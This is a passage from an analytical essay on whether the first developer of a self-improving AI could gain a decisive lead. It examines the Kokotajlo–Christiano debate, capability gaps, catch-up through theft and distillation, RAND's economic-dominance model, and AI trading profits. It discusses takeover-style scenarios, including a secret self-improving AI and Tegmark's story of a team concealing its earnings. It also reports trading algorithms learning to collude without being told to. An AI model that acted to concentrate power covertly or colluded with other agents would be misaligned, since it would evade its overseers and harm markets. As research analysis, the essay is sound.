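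Christiano objected that a company that keeps its discoveries to itself gives up the money it could earn by selling them, so it can't buy as many chips as a competitor that sells. Kokotajlo replied that investors and parent companies will cover losses for years. He gave the example of the AI company DeepMind, which was then costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. But if AI made the whole economy grow very quickly, investors in a project with nothing to sell would soon be poor compared with everyone else. A leader can partly avoid this problem by selling the use of its AI while keeping the methods secret, as Google does with its search engine.

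Kokotajlo found the most serious flaw himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose two developers each gain 100 ideas a year, and the leader has 50 that the follower lacks, which puts it six months ahead. Then a wave of published discoveries speeds up the whole field, and both gain 1,000 ideas a year. The 50 secret ideas now give the leader a lead of only 18 days. To stay six months ahead, it would need 500 of them.

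He compared the developers to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway one after the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind. This represents developers that each do all their own research. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind behind both cars, which represents published research, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

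Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, because keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He still thought that a single company would probably have enough of an advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also noted that Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that Christiano's doubts were only about smaller groups such as companies.

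The correction matters much less in a software explosion, where the leader's own AI systems do nearly all of its research. A six-month lead is therefore most likely to be decisive when the self-improvement loop runs inside one company and depends very little on outside work. That scenario is close to the sudden takeoff that Kokotajlo was trying not to assume.

### The gaps in 2025 and 2026

The most useful public measurements come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Because the best score rises by about 14 points a year, a difference in points can be converted into months. Using scores that Epoch AI had collected by May 2026, the main developers compared as follows:

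| Developer | Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Months behind the top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 | – |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 20 April | 150.2 | 7.9 |

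Most of these scores are uncertain by at least three points in either direction, so the order of the top four means little. Also, no company kept the lead for as long as three months. Google had the highest score in November 2025, OpenAI in December, Google again in February, and OpenAI again in March.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, calculated the four-month lag for Epoch AI from models available since January 2026. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months, but the slight increase could easily be noise.

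Edwards and Emberson also give the average gap as 8 points, which at 14 points a year would be nearly seven months, not four. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 explains why such estimates vary. Companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a follower's score rarely matches an earlier leading model's exactly. An analyst can compare the follower with the leading model that scored just above it, which makes the lag look shorter, or just below it, which makes the lag look longer. The writer prefers a third option, drawing smooth trend lines through both sets of scores.

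The estimated lag for Kimi K2.6 depends heavily on which model it is compared with. It came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro, which scores slightly higher, and more than eight months after GPT-5, which scores slightly lower. The trend line gives a figure between the two. Any estimate of how many months a follower is behind probably has an error of at least a month or two.

Chinese companies lag further behind the frontier than the leading American companies do. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to December 2025 every frontier model came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* takes its headline figure from a May 2026 evaluation of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models.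 A reader pointed out in a comment that the American government based its finding that American models are best partly on tests that only it can run.

Other reports describe the two countries as nearly level. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) says Stanford University's AI Index puts their top models only 2.7% apart. A small difference in score can take a long time to close, so the two findings are less contradictory than they look. For example, Kimi K2.6 scores about 5% lower than GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index, a gap equal to more than six months of progress.

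If these gaps stayed the same length in months while progress sped up, they would give the leader the following advantages in effective compute:

| Gap | At the recent pace | Three years of progress a year | Ten years of progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months (OpenAI and its nearest rivals) | 1.6 times | 4 times | 120 times |
| 4 months (closed and open-weight models) | 2.2 times | 10 times | 2,200 times |
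| 7 months (United States and China) | 3.8 times | 56 times | 680,000 times |

For a single company, the top row matters most, because its nearest rival alone can prevent a monopoly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are much less than six months apart, so the premise looks weak for a company unless progress becomes extremely fast. It looks stronger for the United States, which already has about the lead that Harris had in mind.

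These measurements cover only models that the public or paying customers can use. The leading developers have stronger models that they have not released. A company that closed the self-improvement loop and kept the results to itself could get far ahead without any change in these tables. Its public models might even look worse than its rivals' if it used most of its chips for research.

### How followers catch up

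Followers rarely have to rediscover everything, and sometimes they only need to learn that something can be done. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, it didn't publish the training method, but it did publish a graph showing that the models did better when they used more computing power on a problem. About four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. R1 scores 139 on the index, between o1-mini, one of those first OpenAI models, at 137 and the full version of o1 at 143.

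Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. Even if they bring no documents, knowing which approaches failed can save a new employer months of experiments. A company can try to prevent this with high pay and strict contracts, or by telling each employee only part of the method.

A third route is distillation, in which the follower pays for access to the leader's model, collects a large number of its answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This is far cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. The leader can prevent it completely by keeping the model for internal use, but then gives up the revenue from selling access.

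The lead could also be lost to theft. Someone who steals the algorithms still needs chips and several months to train a model, but someone who steals the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it as soon as they have enough suitable chips. Situational Awareness warns that China could steal the weights of an automated AI researcher, start its own intelligence explosion and, if it took fewer precautions than the United States, reach superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner thought security at American AI companies was so poor at the time that infiltrating them was essentially trivial.

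Stolen code may not help a rival catch up quickly. Bostrom thought a project could need many months to switch to a better approach, even if it could watch its rival closely. In KatjaGrace's reading group, one participant asked why a government with a copy of the code couldn't just run it. Another replied that the code might be written for different machines, and that the government might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost.

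Kokotajlo replies that leaks happen at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. If AI makes research 100 times faster but a secret still takes a year to get out, most of what leaks will be obsolete. He later added that leaks should also become rarer once AI systems replace the researchers. Competitors would have no researchers to hire or bribe, human spies could not join the research team, and the leader's AI would be better at defending the leader's computers than a follower's AI would be at attacking them.

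This argument is strong against catching up by hiring people, but weaker against the other routes. The follower can use its own AI, even if it is several months older, to work out how the leader's products operate. That AI would copy the products much faster than human engineers do, though perhaps still too slowly if the leader's AI improves 100 times faster than before. Some people outside the research team would still know a good deal, including executives, security staff, government officials and investors who have seen a demonstration.

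Replacing the researchers with AI also makes the weights more valuable to a thief. No spy can take all the knowledge spread among a company's thousands of employees, but if most of it is in one trained model, a single theft could give a follower the equivalent of the entire research staff. The follower would then need only the chips to run it.

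## A model of when a head start grows and when it fades

Copying, hiring and theft help a follower catch up, while the leader's AI, income and chips help it get further ahead. A lead lasts if the leader builds up these advantages faster than it loses them. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the RAND Corporation, models this contest mathematically between two economies, each a country or a group of countries. The model shows which rates a lead depends on, but it can't predict how fast AI will improve.

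### Decisive economic advantage

A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its better AI and higher income widen its lead each year, and when nothing the follower can realistically do would close the gap in time to matter.

A party has a decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, if it already has enough power to dominate the world. A decisive economic advantage depends instead on whether the gap between two economies is growing or shrinking. An economy only 10% richer than its rival could have one if the gap were bound to keep growing, but an economy ten times richer would not if the gap were closing.

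Sytsma doesn't claim that the leader could force anyone to obey it, and leaves open whether economic dominance would turn into political or military power. Bostrom's kind of advantage can lead to economic dominance, but a modest lead can also grow into it.

### Three gaps that feed one another

The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap, Δx, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI. The hardware gap, Δh, is how much more computing capacity the leader has. These gaps, together with ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, determine the income gap, Δy.

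Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two economies. A gap of 0 means they are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The gaps change each year as follows:

yearly change in Δx = φ + λx Δx + β × (Δz or Δh, whichever is smaller)

yearly change in Δz = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ × (Δz − Δh, if that is positive)

yearly change in Δh = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

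| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Extra yearly growth of each gap during the head start | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology, through data and experience | 0 to 1 |
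| ρ | How much better technology widens its use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A negative λ means that a gap shrinks if nothing adds to it, because the follower imitates the leader, buys what the leader buys or builds its own equivalent. At λ = −0.14, a gap halves in about five years. Only λx can be positive. A positive λx means that the leader's better AI helps it improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up, which Sytsma counts as an intelligence explosion.

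A leader's income depends on how quickly investment follows productivity. If capital adjusts quickly, a leader that is twice as productive has the buildings and machines to match right away, and earns twice as much. If capital adjusts slowly, it earns only about 1.6 times as much at first, and the rest of the gain comes as it saves and invests.

A "six-month head start" here means that outside advantages, such as better research institutes or looser regulation, widen all three gaps for six months and then fade. It doesn't mean that the follower is six months behind. With φ at the middle of its range, the leader's technology is about 28% better than the follower's after those six months.

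### How a lead can grow without self-improvement

Suppose that the head start is over, λx is negative and both economies have plenty of hardware. The technology gap then shrinks through diffusion and grows through the leader's wider use of AI. These balance when Δx equals β Δz divided by the size of λx. A technology gap of that size adds ρ times as much to the deployment gap each year, while the deployment gap loses λz Δz. The lead therefore grows if

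βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, a loop in which wider use improves the AI and better AI leads to wider use. The right side is how quickly the two gaps close by themselves.

If hardware is scarce, the leader can only deploy as much AI as its chips can run, so the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap. The leader uses its higher income to buy more chips, runs more AI on them, learns from the experience and earns more. The same reasoning gives

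βμ > λx(λh + μ)

This condition also makes the gap grow when capital is slow, though it takes longer. A shortage of chips can therefore protect the leader, because the leader can afford to expand its supply and the follower can't.

Sytsma gives example values for several possible futures. In the "scaling wall", AI improvement stalls and advantages fade quickly. The "development flywheel" has strong feedback between use and quality, and the "stable gap" has moderate feedback and scarce hardware. Putting their values into the two conditions gives:

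| Example | Ample hardware: βρ against λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 | Fades in both cases |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.01 < 0.015 | Grows with ample hardware, fades with scarce hardware |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 | Grows in both cases |

The stable gap depends on the leader being short of chips, and even then it slowly shrinks, halving about every 32 years. If β and μ were each 20% higher, the lead would meet the condition for growth but take nearly 190 years to double. A switch from fading to growing can therefore make almost no difference within anyone's lifetime, so the speed of the change matters at least as much as its direction.

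### The simulations

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters. Sytsma based some of the ranges on past technologies, such as the spread of smartphones and the time it takes to build a chip factory, but had no evidence for β and ρ. For each simulation, Sytsma drew a value for each parameter at random, with every value in a range equally likely, and followed the two economies for 20 years. The 4,000 runs were divided equally among four lengths of head start and the two speeds of capital.

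Sytsma defines extreme dominance as a 100-fold income gap. A leader that starts with the same income as the follower must grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach that gap in 20 years. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, that would be ten times the follower's entire income.

| Head start | Lead fades (fast / slow capital) | Leader reaches 100 times the follower's income (fast / slow capital) |
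|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

In the remaining runs, the gap is still growing after 20 years but has not reached 100-fold. These make up 27% of runs after a six-month head start with fast capital, and 33% with slow capital. Sytsma counts them as decisive economic advantages too, although the leader ends up only about 30% richer on average. A rival that close behind after two decades has hardly lost, so the 100-fold runs are much closer to what the scenario describes.

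Of the 2,024 runs that reach a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) include self-improvement. Another 80 reach it by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two through the development flywheel alone. Runs with self-improvement take about ten years on average to reach the gap. In a blog post also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma adds that some take only three years, and that the median without self-improvement is about 14.5 years. Most self-improving runs are therefore much slower than a scenario in which one company becomes dominant within months.

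### Why six months is not a threshold

About a fifth of the runs converge, whether the head start lasts three months or two years. In the model's equations, doubling all the gaps doubles all the forces that widen or close them, so the size of a lead doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks. A longer head start only gives the feedback a larger gap to multiply, so more runs reach a 100-fold gap within 20 years.

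We therefore can't use the simulations to determine whether a six-month head start is enough. If the model is roughly right, no length of head start guarantees dominance, because even a two-year one fades if the feedback is weak. If the feedback is strong, a three-month head start can grow into dominance.

In real competition, a follower that is far behind may catch up faster because it has more to copy. Sytsma notes that in a model with this feature, some of the gaps that now diverge would instead settle at a very large but finite size.

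The gap in income can also grow even if the follower is no further behind in time. When both sides speed up, the same delay produces a larger gap, as with the two cars in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

### How much depends on self-improvement

The simulations draw λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in about five-eighths of them. A positive λx is enough for divergence, because the technology gap then grows by itself and the other links can only add to it. Most of the runs therefore diverge because of the range chosen for λx.

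λx is what remains of the leader's self-improvement after diffusion has closed part of the gap. If AI improved itself very quickly but its methods leaked just as quickly, λx would be zero or negative. Assuming a positive value therefore means assuming both of the scenario's first two premises, that AI research speeds itself up and that rivals can't keep pace. Sytsma derived the top of the range from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress, assuming that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader.

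Roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, or 78%, reach a 100-fold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, 82 do, or about 5%. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that self-improvement outruns diffusion should therefore expect a 100-fold gap in about 20% of cases, well below the headline figures of 45% and 53%, while someone who is sure of it should expect one in about 78%.

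Those figures also assume that λx stays constant for 20 years, but in Davidson and Houlden's model, returns fall as software improves. A leader whose software stopped improving after a year or two would have a negative λx long before the ten years that the average self-improving run takes. It could still stay ahead if it had used its lead to get more chips and factories by then, but this slower reinvestment route rarely leads to a 100-fold gap in these simulations.

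### How fast technology spreads

The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. When both are at their midpoint of 0.5, βρ is 0.25, while λxλz is only about 0.11 even with the fastest diffusion in the simulations. So when hardware is ample, average feedback outweighs the fastest diffusion. The development flywheel rarely produces a 100-fold gap by itself because the leader soon runs short of chips, and progress then depends on income and hardware.

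Diffusion may also be much faster than these ranges allow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. In its model, diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining capability gap each month, or a rate of about 1.3 a year, compared with at most 0.30 in the RAND simulations. If nothing widened the gap, it would halve in under seven months at Gan's rate, but would take more than two years at the fastest RAND rate.

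The comparison is only rough because the two models measure capability on different scales. Gan's 10.6% is also the rate needed to match a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, not a measurement. In that scenario, the follower would take about 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped completely. But the difference could change the result. With a diffusion rate of 1.3, the lead in the "stable gap" example would fade even with ample hardware, although the lead in the "development flywheel" example would still grow.

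Gan's model also shows why a follower that is six months behind can need twelve months to catch up. Diffusion provides 81% of its progress at first, but there is less left to copy as the gap closes, so the follower has to rely more and more on its own slower research. If the leader keeps moving at a steady pace, the gap settles at

(leader's speed − speed of the follower's own research) ÷ diffusion rate

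A lead can also hold steady instead of fading or growing without limit. If the leader is permanently better at research, it stays ahead by a fixed amount, and doubling the diffusion rate halves that amount. Followers have recently stayed a few months behind, which looks more like this case than either extreme. This pattern could change if one developer's AI started doing nearly all of that developer's research.

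### What happens when the follower fights back

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could stop a lead that would otherwise grow to a 100-fold gap. The follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own, then adopts one of two policies and keeps it for the rest of the 20 years.

"Full-stack denial" targets the leader's research and hardware together, for example by restricting its access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to build more. At medium strength, it lowers β and μ by 20%, raises τ by 40%, and reduces λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and lists of trusted suppliers to keep the leader's products out of other markets. At medium strength, it lowers ρ by 20%, β by 10% and λz by 0.02. For both policies, the changes are half as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version.

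| Policy | 100-fold gap avoided, with self-improvement | 100-fold gap avoided, without self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | under 1% | 14% |

When medium denial fails to prevent a 100-fold gap, it still delays it by about 11 months with self-improvement and nearly five years without it. With self-improvement, strong denial prevents a 100-fold gap about a quarter of the time if the follower starts it while the gap is small, but the chance falls quickly as the gap grows. Without self-improvement, strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, so timing matters mainly for weaker policies.

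Policy has little effect on a self-improving leader in these simulations, but that result depends heavily on the policies that Sytsma chose. Positive values of λx range up to 0.50, and medium denial lowers λx by only 0.04, which makes it negative in about 8% of the self-improving draws. Strong denial lowers it by 0.06, which makes it negative in about 12%. The shares of 100-fold gaps avoided are similar, at 6% and 12%. So in these simulations, a small reduction in self-improvement rarely stops it. A policy that halted the leader's automated research would lower λx much more, but the simulations did not include one.

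The figures for runs without self-improvement come from only about 80 runs, in parts of the parameter ranges where the feedback happened to be strong. They are also hard to reconcile with the definition of decisive economic advantage, which requires that the follower can't restore the balance. If a rival can prevent extreme dominance in 68% or 93% of these cases after the gap has reached fivefold, the advantage was not decisive in most of them.

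The leader can also slow the follower by keeping its methods secret or restricting the follower's access to chips. In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Security that stops half of the leaks, and so halves the diffusion rate, adds only about three months, raising the total to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

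### Applying the model to a company

A country is in some ways a simpler competitor than a company, because it pays for chips out of its whole economy, whereas a company can raise money from investors before it has any income. The model also has only one follower. A real company that pulled ahead of its nearest rival would still face several others, and its suppliers could help them. Because the model assumes competitive markets, it leaves out the ways companies usually protect a lead, such as exclusive contracts and buying rivals.

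*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) applies similar mathematics to companies. In its model, four AI developers start out equal. A company with a slightly better model attracts more customers, and their usage provides data for improving its next model. If companies learn from this data fast enough relative to how quickly it goes out of date, a small advantage grows until one company has a monopoly. If they learn too slowly, the advantage fades and all four survive. The development flywheel has the same kind of threshold, but with deployment across an economy in place of customer data.

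Their standard settings, which they chose rather than measured, are below the threshold. In one simulation with these settings, permanently raising one company's research investment by 50% gave it nearly the whole market within five years. Its rivals lost customers, so they earned less and could invest less, which made their models even less attractive. A temporary head start can therefore fade in a market where a permanent advantage leads to monopoly.

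The data loop requires customers. A first developer that kept its best model for internal use would get no customer data from it, so it would depend almost entirely on self-improvement to stay ahead. If it sold access, it would gain data and income but expose itself to distillation. A developer that chose secrecy would therefore give up one of the two main ways a lead can grow without self-improvement, and delay the other until it found a way to profit from its AI.

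The interventions in the simulations are also ones that a foreign rival would use, because it can't give the leader orders. The leader's own legislature could require the company to share its methods, which would lower λx, or tax income that would otherwise buy chips, which would lower μ. In the "development flywheel" example with scarce hardware, reducing μ from 0.1 to below about 0.036, a cut of nearly two-thirds in the rate of reinvestment, would make the lead fade. If λx is positive, no reduction in μ is enough, because the technology gap grows even when the leader puts no extra income into hardware. A legislature would then have to slow the research itself or make its results spread faster.

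## Whether the first developer could take over financial markets

A developer that keeps its best model to itself has no customers for it, so it needs another way to pay for chips. The third premise is that it could get the money by trading. In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, posted that the easiest way to make money fast from a superhuman AI would be in financial markets, "almost by definition". He concluded that the first lab to build one would almost certainly keep quiet about it for as long as possible, because trading "beats charging for API access" (selling use of the model). The post, quoted in gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), doesn't estimate how much such a lab could earn.

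In *The Last Invention of Man*, a story by the physicist Max Tegmark published in Nautilus, a secretive group called the Omega team builds a self-improving AI inside a technology company. The team needs money but decides against trading in financial markets. It earns its first income on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks such as transcribing audio. Every dollar the team spends on rented computers brings in more than two, so it doubles its money every eight hours. But the site has a limited number of tasks, and the team soon finds that it can't earn more than about $1 million a day without attracting attention.

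The Omegas then consider the stock market, where they expect to do much better than other investors but earn far less than they could by selling their own products. They start a media company instead, and after three months its animated series bring in over $100 million a day. The story is fiction and proves nothing, but the Mechanical Turk episode illustrates a real problem for traders, who gain little from a very high rate of return if it only works on small sums.

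### Where a trading edge could come from

A trader has an edge if it knows something that the market price doesn't yet reflect. A first developer could get this edge from better forecasts, from speed, or from knowing what its own unreleased technology can do.

*ChatGPT Can't Pick the Stocks* (Levine, 2026) describes two basic ways to forecast prices with AI. One is to train a statistical model on past prices, which is roughly what quantitative hedge funds do. The other is to ask a chatbot which stocks will go up. A developer with thousands of automated researchers could do both, and have the researchers invent new statistical models around the clock.

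Faster trading is probably worth less to the developer than it sounds. Trading firms already react in thousandths of a second or less, while a large language model usually takes seconds to answer. The economists Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimated in 2022 that races between the fastest traders were worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, enough to pay for only a few data centres. The developer could gain more from AI where reading is the slow part, for example by using it to work through a 300-page company filing before human analysts have finished reading the summary.

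Knowledge of unreleased technology could be worth much more. On 27 January 2025 the chip designer Nvidia lost 17% of its value, or almost $600 billion, as investors reacted to the quality and low cost of DeepSeek's R1 model. Someone who had bet against 1% of Nvidia's shares would have made about $6 billion that day. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, so trading profits have already paid for one serious AI developer. There is no evidence that High-Flyer bet against Nvidia, and the fall would have been hard to time because it came a week after DeepSeek published the model.

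### How a large trade moves the price

Anyone who buys a lot of shares pushes up the price they pay for the rest. Researchers have measured this market impact for decades, and a simple formula fits most of the results:

price change = c × daily volatility × √(amount traded ÷ normal daily volume)

Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price movement, and c depends on the market but is usually around 1. If a stock has a daily volatility of 2% and c is 1, buying a quarter of a normal day's volume moves the price by about 1%, because the square root of a quarter is a half.

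The evidence for the shape of this formula, known as the square-root law, is strong. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) surveyed the whole Tokyo Stock Exchange and lists earlier studies from several countries, most of which also found a relationship close to a square root. The size of the effect varies more. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) used 178 days of trading in Apple shares and found c to be 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. With those values, the trade in the example would move the price by 0.7% or 0.3%. Vasaikar had to guess which anonymous trades belonged to the same buyer, so the exact figure is uncertain.

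A very capable AI could split up and time its orders better than people do, but it probably couldn't avoid price impact altogether. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) used Tokyo data that identify individual traders, and found that even the small orders that make up a large trade follow a similar square-root law. The paper presents this as evidence that impact comes mechanically from trading itself. If so, the AI could not reduce its impact much by hiding what it knows.

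The law also shows how much to trade. Suppose the stock in the example trades $10 billion a day and the AI correctly forecasts a 1% rise. It should keep buying until its purchases have pushed the price up by 1%, which happens at a quarter of the day's volume, or $2.5 billion. Its average purchase price is two-thirds of 1% above the starting price, so it makes a third of 1%, or about $8.3 million. If it forecasts a rise of only 0.5%, it should stop at $625 million and will make about $1 million, so halving the forecast rise cuts the profit to an eighth.

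This calculation can be extended to the whole US stock market, where investors traded an average of 17.4 billion shares a day in July 2026, according to SIFMA's *Monthly Market Metrics and Trends* (2026). If the average share costs $50, that is $870 billion a day. The table assumes that the AI has the same edge on every stock on all 250 trading days of the year.

| Edge on each day's trades | Yearly return on a small sum, without impact | Share of all trading that earns most | Yearly profit |
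|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 28% | 0.25% | $0.2 billion |
| 0.5% | 250% | 6% | $23 billion |
| 1% | 1,100% | 25% | $180 billion |

These profit estimates are too high, because the AI also has to sell what it bought. If selling moves prices as much as buying does, the best strategy is to trade a quarter as much, which also cuts the profits to a quarter. The bottom row is also hardly realistic. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) notes that the square-root law holds only for trades that are a small enough share of volume and neither very fast nor very slow. Nobody knows what would happen if one trader did a quarter of all buying on the US stock market.

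Even so, market impact alone doesn't refute the premise. It makes a modest edge almost worthless to a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars, but an AI with an enormous edge could still earn a lot, and it could also trade bonds, currencies and commodities. Impact matters even less when the AI is betting on a rare, large price move. A bet against 1% of Nvidia's shares in January 2025 would have equalled about one normal day's trading volume. Building it up over a week or two might have moved the price by 3%, compared with the 17% fall that followed.

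### Why other traders would stop dealing

To beat the market, a trader needs other people to do worse than the market, and those people have some choice about whether to keep trading. Suppose someone offers to sell you a share for $100. If you know that she is rational and may be better informed than you, her offer is a reason to think the share is worth less than $100. The no-trade theorem, proved by the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey in 1982, shows that private information gives nobody a reason to trade if everyone starts with the same beliefs, has already made every trade that is useful for other reasons, and knows that everyone else is rational.

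Real markets don't meet these conditions. People sell shares to buy houses, pension funds have to invest their members' contributions every month, airlines buy protection against rising fuel prices, and many traders are overconfident. A first developer could profit from trading with all of them. But market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, offer worse prices when they suspect the other side knows more than they do. If their losses mounted, they would charge everyone more or stop quoting prices in the affected markets, and the AI would have fewer people to trade with.

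Rivals would also look for the same opportunities. The developer's edge depends on how much its forecasts improve on those of the next-best trader, who can buy access to a model that may be only a few months behind. Many funds already do something like this. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* argues that dozens of funds using the same two or three AI models will end up with the same positions. It compares this with the summer of 2025, when funds that bet on some stocks and against others lost an estimated 4% in under two months while the market rose 8%. When many funds hold the same positions, profits are smaller and sudden losses are more likely.

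However, AI traders may compete less than people expect. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated markets in which trading algorithms learn by trial and error. Goldstein (2026) reported in a presentation for the European Central Bank that the algorithms learned to trade less aggressively against one another without being told to collude, and earned more than they would have under normal competition.

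In some simulations, the algorithms learned to hold back as long as the others did, and to trade aggressively after price movements that suggested another algorithm had stopped doing so. In others, an algorithm permanently abandoned a risky strategy after a trade went badly, even when the strategy would have been profitable later. The researchers called this "artificial stupidity". Goldstein told Fortune (2025) that in both cases holding back is good for the algorithms "in the long run". If real AI traders behaved like this, the profits from trading would last longer, but several firms would share them.

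### What the most profitable traders earn

The Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, is probably the nearest thing so far to a superhuman trader. Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) reports that it returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, using statistical models that its staff built and kept secret. At that rate, $10 billion would become about $1.6 trillion in ten years. But Renaissance limited the fund to roughly $10 billion, paid out the profits and stopped taking outsiders' money, because its strategies would not have worked with much more. Medallion made just over $100 billion in three decades. This is very good evidence that a small group can beat the market for a long time by keeping its methods secret, and that doing so need not lead to control of the market.

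Jane Street, an American trading firm that acts as a market maker, had $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025, more than any Wall Street bank (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). It took in $16.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (PPC Land, 2026) and had passed $40 billion for the year by mid-August.

Some of this money comes from investing in AI companies, not from trading. Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025) reports that private investments added about $830 million to Jane Street's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, mostly from Anthropic. Even if all $39.6 billion had come from trading, a firm earning that much every year would need more than a century to buy Apple at its November 2026 value of $5.1 trillion.

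Jane Street's loss of about $15 billion in July 2026 had a lot to do with its investment in a hedge fund run by Aschenbrenner, who had unusual insight into AI. The fund is called Situational Awareness, after the work he wrote. Sen (2026), in *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*, attributes the whole loss to the firm's exposure to the fund, while Doherty and colleagues also mention bad bets on Asian stocks.

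The fund had borrowed heavily to buy shares in AI companies. When the shares fell, its lenders demanded money, and it had to sell most of its publicly traded investments to a larger firm, Citadel, at more than 10% below market value. Fortune (2026) reports that the fund lost 67% in July but was still up 80% for the year, which means it had grown more than fivefold in the first six months.

Someone with good judgement about AI made enormous returns in public markets, as far as we know without an unreleased model. But a trader who borrows to grow faster can be right about the next five years and still run out of money in a bad month. The first developer could avoid this risk by not borrowing, but then its trading profits would take longer to pay for its chips.

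### Live tests of AI traders

Language models have had much less impressive results in trading tests. In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, which gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained 22% and a DeepSeek model gained 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31%, Grok 4 lost 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 57% and GPT-5 lost 63%. On average, the six models lost 28%.

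Two academic tests were broader. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had 21 models manage portfolios for 50 days, using live data from the US stock market and a prediction market, where people bet on events. Models that scored higher on a popular chatbot ranking did not reliably make more money. *When Agents Trade* (2025) ran several trading agents every day for two months, testing each with different underlying models. An agent's design, such as how it handled risk and past decisions, affected the results more than the choice of model did.

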